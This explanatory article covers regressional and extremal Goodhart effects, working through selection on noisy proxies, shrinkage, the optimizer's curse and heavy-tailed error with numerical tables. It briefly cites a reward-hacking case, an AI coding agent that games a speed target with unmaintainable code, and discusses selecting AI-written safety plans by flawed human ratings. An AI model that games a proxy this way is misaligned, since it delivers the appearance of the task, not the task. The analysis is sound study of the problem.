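# Regressional and Extremal Goodhart Effects: What Happens When You Select on a Correlated Proxy

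## Choosing by an imperfect measure

Regressional and extremal Goodhart effects are two ways in which choosing by a score can leave the chooser with less than they hoped for. They arise when people cannot observe the quality they want and use a measurable proxy that is correlated with it. An employer hires on test results because they cannot observe an applicant's future work, and an AI developer keeps the model that scored highest on a benchmark. The effects are named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them.

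Scott Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy* illustrates both effects with basketball. Height correlates with basketball ability and directly improves it. But the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches (1.91 m) tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. This shortfall is the regressional effect. It occurs because ability also depends on speed, coordination and years of practice, and a man picked for height alone is likely to be ordinary in all three.

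Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, reached 2.72 m and needed leg braces to walk. The growth that made him so tall also damaged his body, so the rule "taller is better", which is fair among ordinary men, fails for him. This failure is the extremal effect, and bad luck in his other talents played no part in it. A scout who drafts the seven-footer makes a sensible bet and should expect a bit less than the height suggests, but at Wadlow's height the rule is false.

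### The terms

Call what the chooser wants the true value, V, and the measured quantity the proxy, or score, U. The error X is the difference between them:

U = V + X

The subtraction needs a common scale, so a scout can measure both height and ability in standard deviations above the average, a standard deviation being the usual measure of a group's spread. The equation assumes nothing more, since any two numbers have a difference. It becomes informative only with an added claim about X, for example that X is independent of V, so that good and bad candidates face the same distribution of errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post on the mathematics of the independent case, acknowledges that X may be "a sort of unnatural construction" and that the world may actually consist of pairs of U and V.

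Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other, from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear tendency) to 1 (a perfect rising line). It always describes a particular group, so a correlation between height and ability among ordinary men may not hold among men over 2.5 m, or within a team whose members are all about the same height.

The conditional expectation of V given a score is the average true value among candidates with that score. Suppose height and ability correlate at 0.5 and average ability rises linearly with height. Then men who are four standard deviations above average in height are, on average, two standard deviations above average in ability.

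There are two standard ways to choose. In threshold selection, the chooser accepts every candidate whose score U is at least t, so the expected true value V of an accepted candidate is E[V | U ≥ t]. In best-of-n selection, the chooser draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Raising t or n increases the selection strength, or how selective the chooser is. The two procedures behave similarly. For example, the best of 100 candidates resembles a typical member of the top 1%.

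### Goodhart's remark and Garrabrant's four effects

In the early 1970s, central banks began to use monetary targets. Each bank tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had most steadily tracked national income, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns seemed to be in the measures the banks had picked. In *Problems of monetary management* (1975), a Sydney conference paper, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a blog repost of an account written in Goodhart's own voice, gives this history and calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

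Neither sentence explains why the collapse happens. Garrabrant's post distinguished four mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gave each a simple model. In these models, a "regulator" who cannot act on the goal itself sets a threshold on a metric and permits everything that scores at or above it.

In the regressional case, the metric is the goal plus normally distributed noise. A candidate with a very high score probably has both a high true value and a large error in its favour, which puts its true value below its score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four effects and say that it affects every inexact metric. Selection still works in this model, because candidates above the threshold have a higher average true value than candidates overall.

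In the extremal case, selection reaches scores where the relation between score and true value differs from the one people observed in ordinary cases. Either their formula for that relation was only an approximation, or a different process operates at those scores.

Causal Goodhart effects come from intervening on the proxy. A teacher who alters the grades in the register raises the metric without teaching students anything, because grades are a result of learning and not a cause of it. The alteration breaks the correlation that previously existed between grades and learning.

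Adversarial effects need a second party with its own goals, who sees what the chooser rewards and responds by altering the pool of candidates or their scores. In the usual story, which may be legend, British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect the money.

Regressional and extremal effects arise entirely from which candidates score highest on the proxy. The candidates already exist and the chooser doesn't change them, so neither effect requires an intervention or an opponent.

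People can anticipate a regressional effect from past data far more easily than an extremal one. The difference resembles that between interpolation, or estimating within the range of one's data, and extrapolation, or estimating beyond it. A scout with records of a thousand players between 1.75 m and 2.15 m tall can see how loosely ability follows height and lower expectations to match, but the records contain nothing about a man of 2.72 m. Even years of mild selection, in which taller recruits keep turning out better, can give the scout no warning of what happens at greater heights. The comparison is loose, because a noisy score can also exceed everything in the records when the underlying relation hasn't changed.

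### Three questions about the winner

Complaints about choosing by scores tend to run together three questions:

- Is the winner overrated? That is, does its score exceed its true value on average?
- Is the winner the best candidate? That is, does the highest U belong to the same candidate as the highest V?
- Does selecting harder still raise expected true value? That is, does E[V | U ≥ t] keep rising as t rises?

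The answers can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Value and error then contribute equally to the spread of scores, and on average half of any score is error. Over the whole group, the correlation between the score U and the value V is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and most fields would consider U a good predictor of V.

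| Group kept | Average score U | Average true value V | Correlation of U and V within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.38 |
| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 0.30 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 0.25 |

The people selected are overrated by a factor of two, and the absolute gap between their scores and their true value widens from 1.24 to 2.38 as the selection threshold rises. Their true value still rises at every step, and with normal noise it never stops rising. The chance that the top scorer is also the best candidate is exactly three in four with two candidates, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of candidates grows.

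The top scorer can still be the best bet even when someone with a lower score is almost certainly better. Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, notes that the average player in the NBA, the main American professional basketball league, is about 6 feet 7 inches (2.01 m) tall, and that many thousands of taller American men do not play in it. Some shorter man is almost certainly a better player than the tallest one available. But the scout doesn't know which one, and Lewis would still bet on someone of 6 feet 11 inches against someone of 6 feet 4 inches.

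The winner can be overrated and still be the best candidate, for example if an examiner's only error is to add the same three points to every paper. If the chooser has already pulled each noisy score towards the group average by the right amount (statisticians call this shrinkage), the winner is no longer overrated on average, but another candidate may well be better.

Selecting harder can also stop helping. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) work through a case in which true value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution, which yields large positive errors more often than a normal one does. Past a certain threshold, raising the bar leaves fewer candidates but doesn't change their expected true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart's law. Under a strong one, further selection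 does harm, as drafting by height all the way up to Wadlow would.

So if winners repeatedly fall short of their scores, that shows they were overrated. It isn't by itself evidence for selecting less strictly, because in the table stricter selection increases both the shortfall and the benefit.

### Whether noise deserves Goodhart's name

Not everyone accepts that the regressional effect belongs under Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a reply to Garrabrant's post, supposes that average ability keeps rising with height, even among the tallest players. Choosing by height will still miss the best player, but height was an imperfect measure to begin with and is no worse a measure at the top, so it has not ceased to be a good measure and no regularity has collapsed. The reply argues that even people who have never heard of Goodhart find it obvious that imperfect measurement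 leads to imperfect choices, and it would reserve the name for failures beyond the "irreducible error" in any imperfect correlation. Manheim answered by pointing to his paper with Garrabrant, which concedes in a footnote that its categories "do not match what was originally discussed".

The reply mentions in brackets, and sets aside, the fact that correlation usually falls within a narrow range of scores. In later formal work, El-Mhamdi and Hoang judge a measure by its correlation with the goal among top scorers, and they prove that under normal noise this correlation goes to zero, though "extremely slowly". The last column of the table shows the start of the decline. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) then separates what happens to the correlation from what happens to the goal. It calls the effect benign when the correlation fades but the goal still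 approaches its maximum, weak when the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong when the goal falls to its minimum. Independent normal noise is benign whenever true value varies more than the error does. On this scheme both sides are partly right, because the measure becomes less informative among the remaining candidates but the chooser loses nothing by continuing.

The objector is mostly right about the history. The account in Goodhart's voice ties the law to people changing their behaviour once a target gives them a reason to, and adds that the authorities may also distort things to claim success. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) uses "Goodhart bias" for the error that appears when people learn a published prediction rule and manipulate its inputs. The paper's model also includes ordinary random noise, but the paper does not apply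 the term to that noise. Still, the original episode may have had a regressional part. A central bank that picks the steadiest-looking of several money measures will tend to pick one whose steadiness was partly luck, and should expect some of that steadiness to disappear.

A better reason to count noise as a Goodhart effect is that it can do harm. *Some Comments* assumes that a higher score still means a better candidate on average. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* gives conditions under which this fails even though the error is independent of true value. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, extreme selection yields candidates no better than an unselected group. One reviewer thought the independence assumption implausible, because the usual worry is a proxy that behaves differently in different domains. Smiles on human-looking faces ordinarily indicate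 happy humans, but they would indicate nothing in a world where lifeless imitations far outnumbered people. One of the post's authors agreed that the extremal effect is "overall more important" and said that the interesting part was finding bad outcomes without it.

The labels are no longer used consistently. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still cites the four types in their 2018 form. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines the regressional type as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure. Its example is an AI coding agent that is told to make a program fast and writes fast code that nobody can maintain. Under the definitions given here, that example is closer to extremal, because speed and quality go together under normal effort and diverge only when the agent pushes hard on speed.

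There is a similar disagreement about "the tails come apart", the phrase Lewis popularized for the observation that the people who are most extreme on one trait are seldom the most extreme on a related one. Garrabrant classified it as regressional, while a commenter on his post would have called it extremal. Lewis had considered both explanations. One was "too much of a good thing": great height might reduce a player's agility, which would be an extremal effect. He guessed that such hidden trade-offs are common but thought it would be odd if one lay behind every example. He also showed that the pattern appears in a model with no trade-offs, simply because of the shape of a cloud of correlated points. Garrabrant's classification therefore fits the explanation Lewis preferred. The commenter's view is still understandable, because either mechanism could produce real data in which the tallest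 men are not the best players, and the top few points are usually too few to tell which one did.

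## Why the top scorer is overrated but still the best choice

Suppose the score differs from the true value V only by noise X, and that V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean 0. We can then calculate exactly how much to discount a high score, and the top scorer is still the best choice after the discount.

### From a score to an expected true value

To find E[V | U = u], split the true value into a part proportional to the score and a remainder R:

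V = bU + R

The aim is to pick b so that R has no correlation with U. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together, and the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance (the square of its standard deviation). Because X is independent of V, the covariance of V with U = V + X is simply Var(V). The covariance of bU with U is b(Var(V) + Var(X)). R has no correlation with U when these two are equal, which gives

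b = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

When V and X are independent normal variables, R and U are not merely uncorrelated but independent. A chooser who learns the score therefore learns nothing about R, which averages zero, and so

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The fraction b, which test designers call the reliability of the score, is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true value. It lies between 0 and 1, so a candidate's expected true value is closer to the average than the score is, which statisticians call regression to the mean. If the group average isn't zero, the formula applies to distances from the average. With a reliability of 0.64, for example, an applicant who scores 20 points above average should be about 12.8 points above average in true value.

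The formula works for low scores too, since the people at the bottom were on average unlucky. It also predicts that a candidate who scored u on the first test should score about bu on a second, even if the candidate hasn't changed, because the new error averages zero. A school that coaches its worst scorers and then retests them will see their scores improve even if the coaching is useless.

The expected true value rises linearly with the score, so the higher scorer is always the better choice, however noisy the test. If Var(V) = 1 and Var(X) = 0.5625, the reliability is 0.64 and the correlation between score and true value is 0.8. A candidate who outscores another by a full point is then truly better about 77% of the time, and one who leads by a tenth of a point about 53% of the time. Picking the runner-up because the top scorer was probably lucky doesn't help, since the runner-up was probably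 lucky too, and discounting both scores at the same rate leaves them in the same order.

Whether error is independent of true value matters more here than the amount of noise. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat value and error as normal variables with covariance c, which makes the slope of the line (Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c). If an examiner marks the strongest candidates too harshly, c is negative, and the slope can exceed 1. With the variances above and c = −0.6, it is 1.10, so the winner is *under*rated. The line can also slope downward if error varies more than true value. This could happen when interviewers reward bluster, if the worst workers bluster most and applicants differ more in bluster than in ability. With Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers expected true value by a quarter of a point. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule out a downward slope by requiring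 true value to vary more than error, a condition that isn't needed when error is independent.

### What a larger pool buys

In best-of-n selection, the winner's expected score depends on the expected maximum of n draws. For a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), that maximum is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. V is standard normal in the example, so these figures are also the expected true value of the best candidate in the pool, the one a chooser with perfect information would pick. Scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, so the winner's expected score is 1.25 times the expected maximum. Multiplying that score by the reliability, 0.64, gives the winner's expected true value.

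| Candidates (n) | True value of the best candidate | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.92 | 1.23 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.14 | 2.01 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.05 | 2.59 | 1.46 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.81 | 3.08 | 1.73 |

The three tenfold increases in pool size in the table raise the winner's true value by about 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. The gains shrink because the expected maximum grows very slowly, no faster than √(2 ln n). The overstatement also grows, because it is always 36% of the winner's score, which keeps rising. At every pool size, the winner's true value is 80% of the best candidate's, and that percentage equals the correlation between score and true value.

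The reason to stop testing more candidates is the cost, since a larger pool never gives a worse winner on average. Any money left over can also go toward a better measure. Testing each of 100 candidates twice and averaging the results halves the error variance and raises the winner's expected true value from 2.01 to 2.22. Testing 200 candidates once each takes the same number of tests and yields almost the same value, 2.20. Starting from 1,000 candidates, testing each one twice is clearly better than doubling the pool, yielding 2.86 rather than 2.75.

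### Why the best candidate is usually someone else

The table's second and fourth columns differ because the top scorer and the best candidate are usually different people. Lewis pictures each candidate as a point, with the score on the horizontal axis and the true value on the vertical, so that the points roughly fill a tilted ellipse. Because an ellipse has no sharp corner at the top right, its rightmost point, the top scorer, is lower than its highest point, the best candidate.

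Suppose score and true quality have a correlation of 0.8, and an ellipse drawn around the candidates reaches 4 standard deviations above the mean on both axes. Where the ellipse reaches its highest score, quality is only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and where it reaches its highest quality, the score is also only 3.2. So the top scorer and the best candidate should be different candidates, though both should have very good scores and be very good.

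Lewis also gives an example about wealth. Suppose wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, in equal parts, and that the two are independent. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, around 500 are three above. Both groups have average conscientiousness, so the ten are richer on average. But the most conscientious person is likely to be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in the group of ten, for a total of 5.5, and about 3 above in the group of 500, for a total of 6. The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group. Someone who had to bet on one person, knowing only their intelligence, should still bet on one of the ten.

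With a correlation of 0.5, four standard deviations on one trait predict an expected two on the other. Lewis's essay mistakenly gives this result for an "R-square" of 0.5. R-square is the square of the correlation, so an R-square of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.71 and an expected 2.8 standard deviations. The error makes good predictors look considerably worse than they are.

The picture also depends on having enough points to fill in the ellipse, and a tighter correlation requires more points. With two candidates and a correlation of 0.8, the higher scorer is the better one about 80% of the time. Lewis advises betting on the top scorer, with one exception for people who can spread their bets. For instance, a donor might move on to the second-ranked charity somewhat sooner as extra donations to the first achieve less.

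### Weak correlation among finalists

A firm that hires only the top 1% on an entrance test may later find that test scores hardly predict which of its hires do well in the job. The normal model predicts this even for a good test, so managers shouldn't conclude from it that the test is worthless.

The derivation uses the same split as before, V = bU + R. Selecting on the score changes which values of U remain but leaves R alone, because R is independent of U. Write s for the standard deviation of scores within the selected group. Then the correlation of U and V inside the group is

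b·s / √(b²s² + Var(R))

The tail of a normal distribution falls ever more steeply, so most candidates who clear a high threshold do so by only a little, and their scores bunch together. As the threshold t rises, s shrinks towards zero while Var(R), which is 0.36 in the example, stays the same, so the correlation goes to zero. But the group's average true value is b times its average score, so it is at least b·t and rises without limit.

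In the example, the correlation between score and true value is 0.8 among all candidates, 0.48 in the top 10%, 0.38 in the top 1% and 0.33 in the top 0.1%. Average true value in the three selected groups is 1.40, 2.13 and 2.69. Selecting on score removes most of the variation in score, so the remaining differences in true value among the finalists come mainly from R, which the test does not measure.

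For a high threshold t, Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula gives a correlation of about 1.67/t in this example. The correlation would fall to 0.1 only at a threshold about 13 standard deviations above the average score, which roughly one candidate in 10⁴⁰ would pass. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb for keeping the correlation acceptably high is to keep a fraction of candidates larger than exp(−Var(V) / (2·Var(X))), which is 41% here. The rule concerns only correlation and would be a bad guide to how hard to select, because the top 41% have an average true value of 0.76, less than a third of the average for the top 0.1%.

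The correlation can even turn negative among those chosen if the chooser used more than the score. A commenter on the original posting of Lewis's essay notes that if you keep only the points beyond a diagonal line across the top right corner of a scatter plot, those points slope downward, an effect statisticians call Berkson's paradox. In the commenter's example, mathematics and verbal scores on American college-entrance tests are positively correlated in the population but negatively correlated within a single school, because each school tends to select people with about the same total. Likewise, if a firm hires on the sum of a test score and an interview score, anyone it hired despite a poor test must have interviewed very well. The low test scorers among its employees may then be the better workers, even though the test helped the firm choose.

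To find out whether selection worked, the firm has to compare the people it selected with people it didn't. It could admit a few applicants at random, or follow up some who fell below the threshold. The firm can't tell from the correlation among the finalists, because that correlation can be weak whether or not the test is useful.

### The optimizer's curse

Selection overstates the winner's value even when the candidates, unlike those discussed so far, all have the same true value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) made this point to decision analysts, who rank projects by estimated value and recommend the top one. In its simplest example, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are all worth zero, and the analyst's estimate of each has independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates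 averages 0.85, so a client who follows the recommendation and takes its estimate at face value should expect to be disappointed by that much.

Each estimate here is unbiased. If the analyst repeated the exercise many times, each option's estimates would average out to its true value of zero. But the client sees an option's estimate as a forecast only when that option wins, which happens only when its error is high.

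Smith and Winkler also examined options whose true values are a fixed gap apart. The disappointment figures they published were wrong because of an error in their simulation. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the right ones. In this selection from the corrected results, gaps and disappointments are in units of the noise's standard deviation.

| Gap between options | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
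|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

In the corrected figures, disappointment still shrinks as the gap between the options grows, but much more slowly than in the original figures. At a gap of 2, the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time, but the client should still expect a disappointment four times as large as the one originally printed.

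*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, argues that the analyst's decisions are fine, despite what the word "curse" suggests, and that the error lies in the naive estimates of their results. The post adds that this error carries over into larger plans. An analyst who picks the better-looking option at every branch of a decision tree, and then averages the same estimates to value the whole tree, will overvalue it.

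The older name, "winner's curse", comes from auctions and tenders. The contractor who bids lowest for a job has probably underestimated its cost. Similarly, when researchers report only statistically significant results, those results overstate the size of the effect, especially when the study had little chance of detecting it. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) analyses this problem mathematically. The top score on an AI leaderboard may be too high for the same reason.

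### Shrinkage, and when it changes the choice

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting all estimates before comparing them, which they call "disciplined skepticism". For normal value and noise, the formula derived above gives the right amount of shrinkage. In the first table, it lowers the winning score among 100 candidates from 3.14 to 2.01, which is the winner's expected true value, and so removes the average disappointment.

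The top scorer among 10,000 candidates should have its score discounted by the same fraction as the top scorer among 10. It loses more points only because its score is higher. E[V | U = u] is the expected true value of a candidate with score u, and the other candidates' lower scores add no information about that candidate. This holds only if the chooser knows the spread of true values in the group and each candidate is a separate draw from it. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, describe a case where it fails. If a company repeatedly tests a single change to its product and keeps only the tests that pass, shrinking the surviving estimates is not enough, and the company must also model how it selected them.

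When every score is equally noisy, shrinkage lowers all the estimates by the same proportion and leaves the ranking as it was. It changes the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values follow a standard normal distribution, and compare two candidates:

- Candidate A scores 3 on a crude test whose error variance is 3. The reliability is 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so A's expected true value is 0.75.
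- Candidate B scores 2 on a careful test whose error variance is 0.25. The reliability is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, so B's expected true value is 1.6.

B is the better choice despite its lower score, with about an 81% chance of being truly better than A. A would have needed a score of 6.4 to be an equally good choice. So the rule that the top scorer is the best bet holds only among candidates whom the chooser has measured equally well.

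Unequal noise badly distorts raw rankings. If half the candidates in a pool took the crude test and half the careful one, about 95% of those scoring above 3 would come from the crude test, although the two halves are equally good. Ranking by raw score would then mostly select for bad measurement. The same risk arises whenever a speculative option competes with a well-studied one, because the speculative option's estimate usually has the larger error.

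The weak point of shrinkage is that it requires you to know the variances. Empirical Bayes, a common approach, estimates Var(V) by taking the observed variance of the scores and subtracting the variance that noise alone would produce. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) warn that this estimate is unreliable when there are only a few options, and that shrinkage can pull an option down too far when it really is much better than the rest.

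### Fresh data

A chooser who distrusts the assumptions can test the winner again and discard the first score. The new error did not affect the selection, so the new score is right on average. In the running example, the winner of 100 candidates should score about 2.01 on the second test, and the chooser can use that second score without knowing any variances. But retesting corrects only for error that varies independently between tests. Measuring a seven-footer's height again, for example, gives no new information about his coordination.

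If a second test is impossible, the chooser can divide the existing data, pick the winner on one half and estimate its value on the other. This method, called sample splitting, avoids selection bias in the estimate but uses only half the data to make the choice.

Berman and colleagues separate the quantities involved in this trade. In the first table's row for 100 candidates, the winner's score is 3.14, its true value is 2.01, and the best candidate's true value is 2.51. The winner's score therefore exceeds its own true value by 1.13 and the best candidate's true value by 0.63. The difference between these two overstatements, 0.50, is the chooser's loss from not picking the best candidate, which decision theorists call regret. Correcting the estimate changes the overstatements but not the regret, which changes only if the chooser picks a different candidate.

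In an experiment comparing two treatments, expected regret is the true gap between them times the chance of picking the worse one. Suppose the gap is a fifth of the standard deviation among individuals, and each treatment has 50 participants. Choosing with all the data picks the worse treatment 16% of the time. Choosing with half the data, and saving the other half for an unbiased estimate, raises that to 24%.

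In simulations, Berman and colleagues found no method that was best for every purpose. When treatments were nearly equal, the least biased estimates came from cross-fitting, which repeats sample splitting with the halves swapped and averages the two results. When one treatment was far ahead, the uncorrected estimate did best, because there was little luck to correct for. Picking the treatment with the highest average in the full data gave the lowest regret whenever the treatments differed at all. It also gave the lowest regret in a simulation fitted to data from a commercial testing platform, with 2 to 10 treatments, most of which had no effect. This doesn't conflict with the example of candidates A and B, because these experiments divided participants evenly among the treatments, so the averages were about equally noisy and shrinkage would do little to reorder them.

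It is therefore sensible to select on all the available data and then, if possible, estimate the winner's value on new data. Shrinkage is most useful when new data is hard to get, as at companies that run thousands of experiments a year and usually can't repeat them all. Mudd and colleagues tested it at Meta on A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups and compares the results. They took 167 experiments that the company had later repeated on fresh samples, and checked how well each estimate from the first run predicted the second. The average error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw estimates and 1.121 after ordinary shrinkage, a reduction of 12%. Some of the error came from noise in the repeat runs, which no adjustment to the first estimate can remove, so the improvement in the estimates themselves was probably larger.

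Their own "hybrid" method reduced the error to 1.012, or 21% below the raw figure. It shrinks middling results heavily and very large ones hardly at all. Ordinary shrinkage takes the same fraction off every result, which is right if true effects follow a normal distribution. At Meta it shrank the real winners too much, because a few product changes had much larger effects than a normal distribution would predict. Trusting the most extreme results is a good policy only when they come from rare large effects rather than rare large errors.

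## When rare large errors make higher scores uninformative

Meta could trust its most extreme results because a few product changes had very large effects. Suppose instead that the rare large values are in the error. An examiner usually makes small mistakes but occasionally makes an enormous one, on weak and strong papers alike, so the error is still independent of true value. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if very large values become rare more slowly than under an exponential distribution, and light-tailed otherwise. When the error is heavy-tailed, a candidate's expected true value can rise with the score up to a point and then fall.

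### One huge error or two moderate surprises

A score of 10 could consist of 5 points of true value and 5 of error, or of 10 points of error alone. The shape of the tails determines which is more likely. Suppose true value V and error X are independent and follow the same distribution, centred on zero. The negative logarithms of their probability densities then add, and the likeliest combination is the one with the smallest sum.

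| Type of tail | Cost of a value x | Cost of 5 + 5 | Cost of 0 + 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | x²/2 | 25 | 50 |
| Exponential | x | 10 | 10 |
| Heavy | √x | 4.5 | 3.2 |

Under normal noise, each further point reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so an even split of 5 points each is the most likely way to reach 10. It is about 70 billion times as likely as a single error of 10. With exponential tails, every split is equally likely. With the heavy tail, each further point reduces the probability by a smaller factor than the last, so all 10 points are more likely to come from one source. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, by Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa, places the change exactly at the exponential. If probability falls like exp(−x^k), large scores come from a split when k is above 1 and from a single extreme value when k is below 1.

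In the heavy-tailed row, an extreme score is equally likely to come from the true value or the error, since both follow the same distribution. The winner's expected true value is still half its score, as under normal noise with equal variances, but the chooser now gets either a superb candidate or an ordinary one. A small advantage for the error upsets this balance. If both tails keep that shape but the error's is stretched so that its 99th percentile is twice as large, almost every sufficiently high score is pure error.

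### An example with two levels of skill

*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) uses a model of competing firms that also applies to a single round of hiring. Half the candidates have skill 1 and half have skill 0. Each candidate's score is their skill plus an error drawn from the same distribution, and the employer accepts everyone who scores above a threshold c. The error is either standard normal or Cauchy. The Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²), looks like a bell curve, but its tails are so heavy that it has no mean or variance.

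| Threshold c | Skilled share, normal noise | Skilled share, Cauchy noise | Candidates accepted, Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% | 38% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% | 20% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% | 13% |
| 5 | 99% | 55% | 7% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 53% | 3% |

To clear a threshold of 3, an unskilled candidate needs an error above 3 and a skilled one needs an error above 2. Under normal noise, errors above 2 are 17 times as common as errors above 3, so most of those who pass are skilled. To clear a threshold of 10, the unskilled need an error above 10 and the skilled need an error above 9. Under Cauchy noise, 3.2% of the unskilled and 3.5% of the skilled get one that large, so one point of skill hardly changes a candidate's chance of passing.

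The same thing happens to individual scores. Under Cauchy noise, a candidate with the most favorable score, about 1.6, has a 72% chance of being skilled, while a candidate who scores 10 has only a 55% chance. A chooser who knows how the errors behave should therefore hire the candidate who scored 1.6 over the one who scored 10.

The Cauchy distribution is an extreme choice with infinite variance, but the pattern can also occur when the variance is finite. Under a t distribution with three degrees of freedom, for example, the skilled share peaks at about 74% when the threshold is near 1.7, then falls to 65% at a threshold of 5 and 58% at 10.

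This effect is regressional in its cause. The error has the same distribution for every candidate, nothing about skill changes at high scores, and the winners disappoint only because selecting for a high score also selects for favourable error. Thomas and Kwa also put their post in that category. But Garrabrant's advice for the regressional case, to take the option with the highest score when there is nothing else to go on, fails here. It is right for normal noise, where every score shrinks by the same fraction. In this case, the right amount of shrinkage increases so fast with the score that it reverses the order of the candidates.

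### Why selection still can't do worse than chance

In the Cauchy column the skilled share falls towards 50% but never below it. This is a general result for independent error. A candidate with true value v passes a threshold t whenever the error is at least t − v, and the probability of that can't go down as v goes up. Selection therefore reweights the original pool in favour of better candidates, or at worst leaves the weights equal, and so

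E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V]

The same argument covers best-of-n selection, since a higher true value can only improve a candidate's chance of having the top score.

The guarantee applies to the whole group scoring above a threshold, not to each particular score. Suppose skill is 0 or 1 and the error is usually zero but occasionally exactly 5. A candidate who scores 5 is certain to be unskilled. The guarantee also doesn't account for the cost of searching, so a firm that tests a million applicants and ends up with average ones has lost the money it spent on testing. It also no longer holds if the error depends on true value.

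### The two limit theorems

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* states two theorems about what happens as the threshold t rises without limit. Both assume that V and X are independent.

- If X is subexponential, and its tail is heavier than V's by more than a linear factor, then E[V | U ≥ t] falls back to E[V], the plain average of the pool.
- If X has a tail lighter than an exponential one and V has no upper limit, then E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit.

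Subexponential is a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent draws is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. "By more than a linear factor" means that the ratio P(X ≥ t) / P(V ≥ t) grows faster than t (the proof requires a slightly stronger condition). Thomas and Kwa call the first result catastrophic because the chooser ends up no better off than if they had ignored the scores.

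The linear factor is there because a few winners reach the threshold through true value, and each is worth at least t. For the average to fall back, such winners must become rare faster than their value grows. Suppose the chance of exceeding t is t⁻⁴ for true value and t^−3.5 for error. At a threshold of 10,000, only about one winner in a hundred reaches it through true value, but that winner is worth more than 10,000, which adds over 100 to the group's average. The typical winner then has ordinary true value, while the average keeps growing with the threshold. If V has the heavier tail, as at Meta, the roles of V and X reverse, and selection acts almost entirely on true value.

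Exponential error falls between the cases the two theorems cover. If the true value V is standard normal and the error is exponential with a mean of 1, the expected true value of accepted candidates levels off at one standard deviation above average as the threshold rises. If the mean error is 2, it levels off at half a standard deviation above average.

Thomas and Kwa had in mind someone who generates many AI-written plans for making AI safe and keeps the ones that human raters score highest. If plan quality is light-tailed and the raters' errors are heavy-tailed, extreme selection returns plans no better than random ones. Since nobody knows which kind of tail plan quality has, Thomas and Kwa recommend building evaluators whose errors are light-tailed. They also concede that the errors may well not be independent of plan quality. Ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are harder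 to judge, while some good plans, such as formal proofs, are unusually easy to check.

### When a higher score is always better news

A theorem about the limit is a poor guide to what happens at the thresholds people actually use. Suppose a test usually has standard normal error, but one result in a hundred is a blunder whose error is normal with a standard deviation of 10. The combined error is light-tailed, so in the two-skill example the skilled share must eventually approach 100% as the threshold rises. But the share first rises to 87% at a threshold of 2.5, then drops to 53% at 5, where most of the selected results are blunders. It has recovered only to 63% at a threshold of 50.

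What guarantees that higher scores are always better news is a condition on the whole error density f, not just its tail. Compare two possible true values, a and b, where b is the larger. A score u multiplies the odds in favour of b by

f(u − b) / f(u − a)

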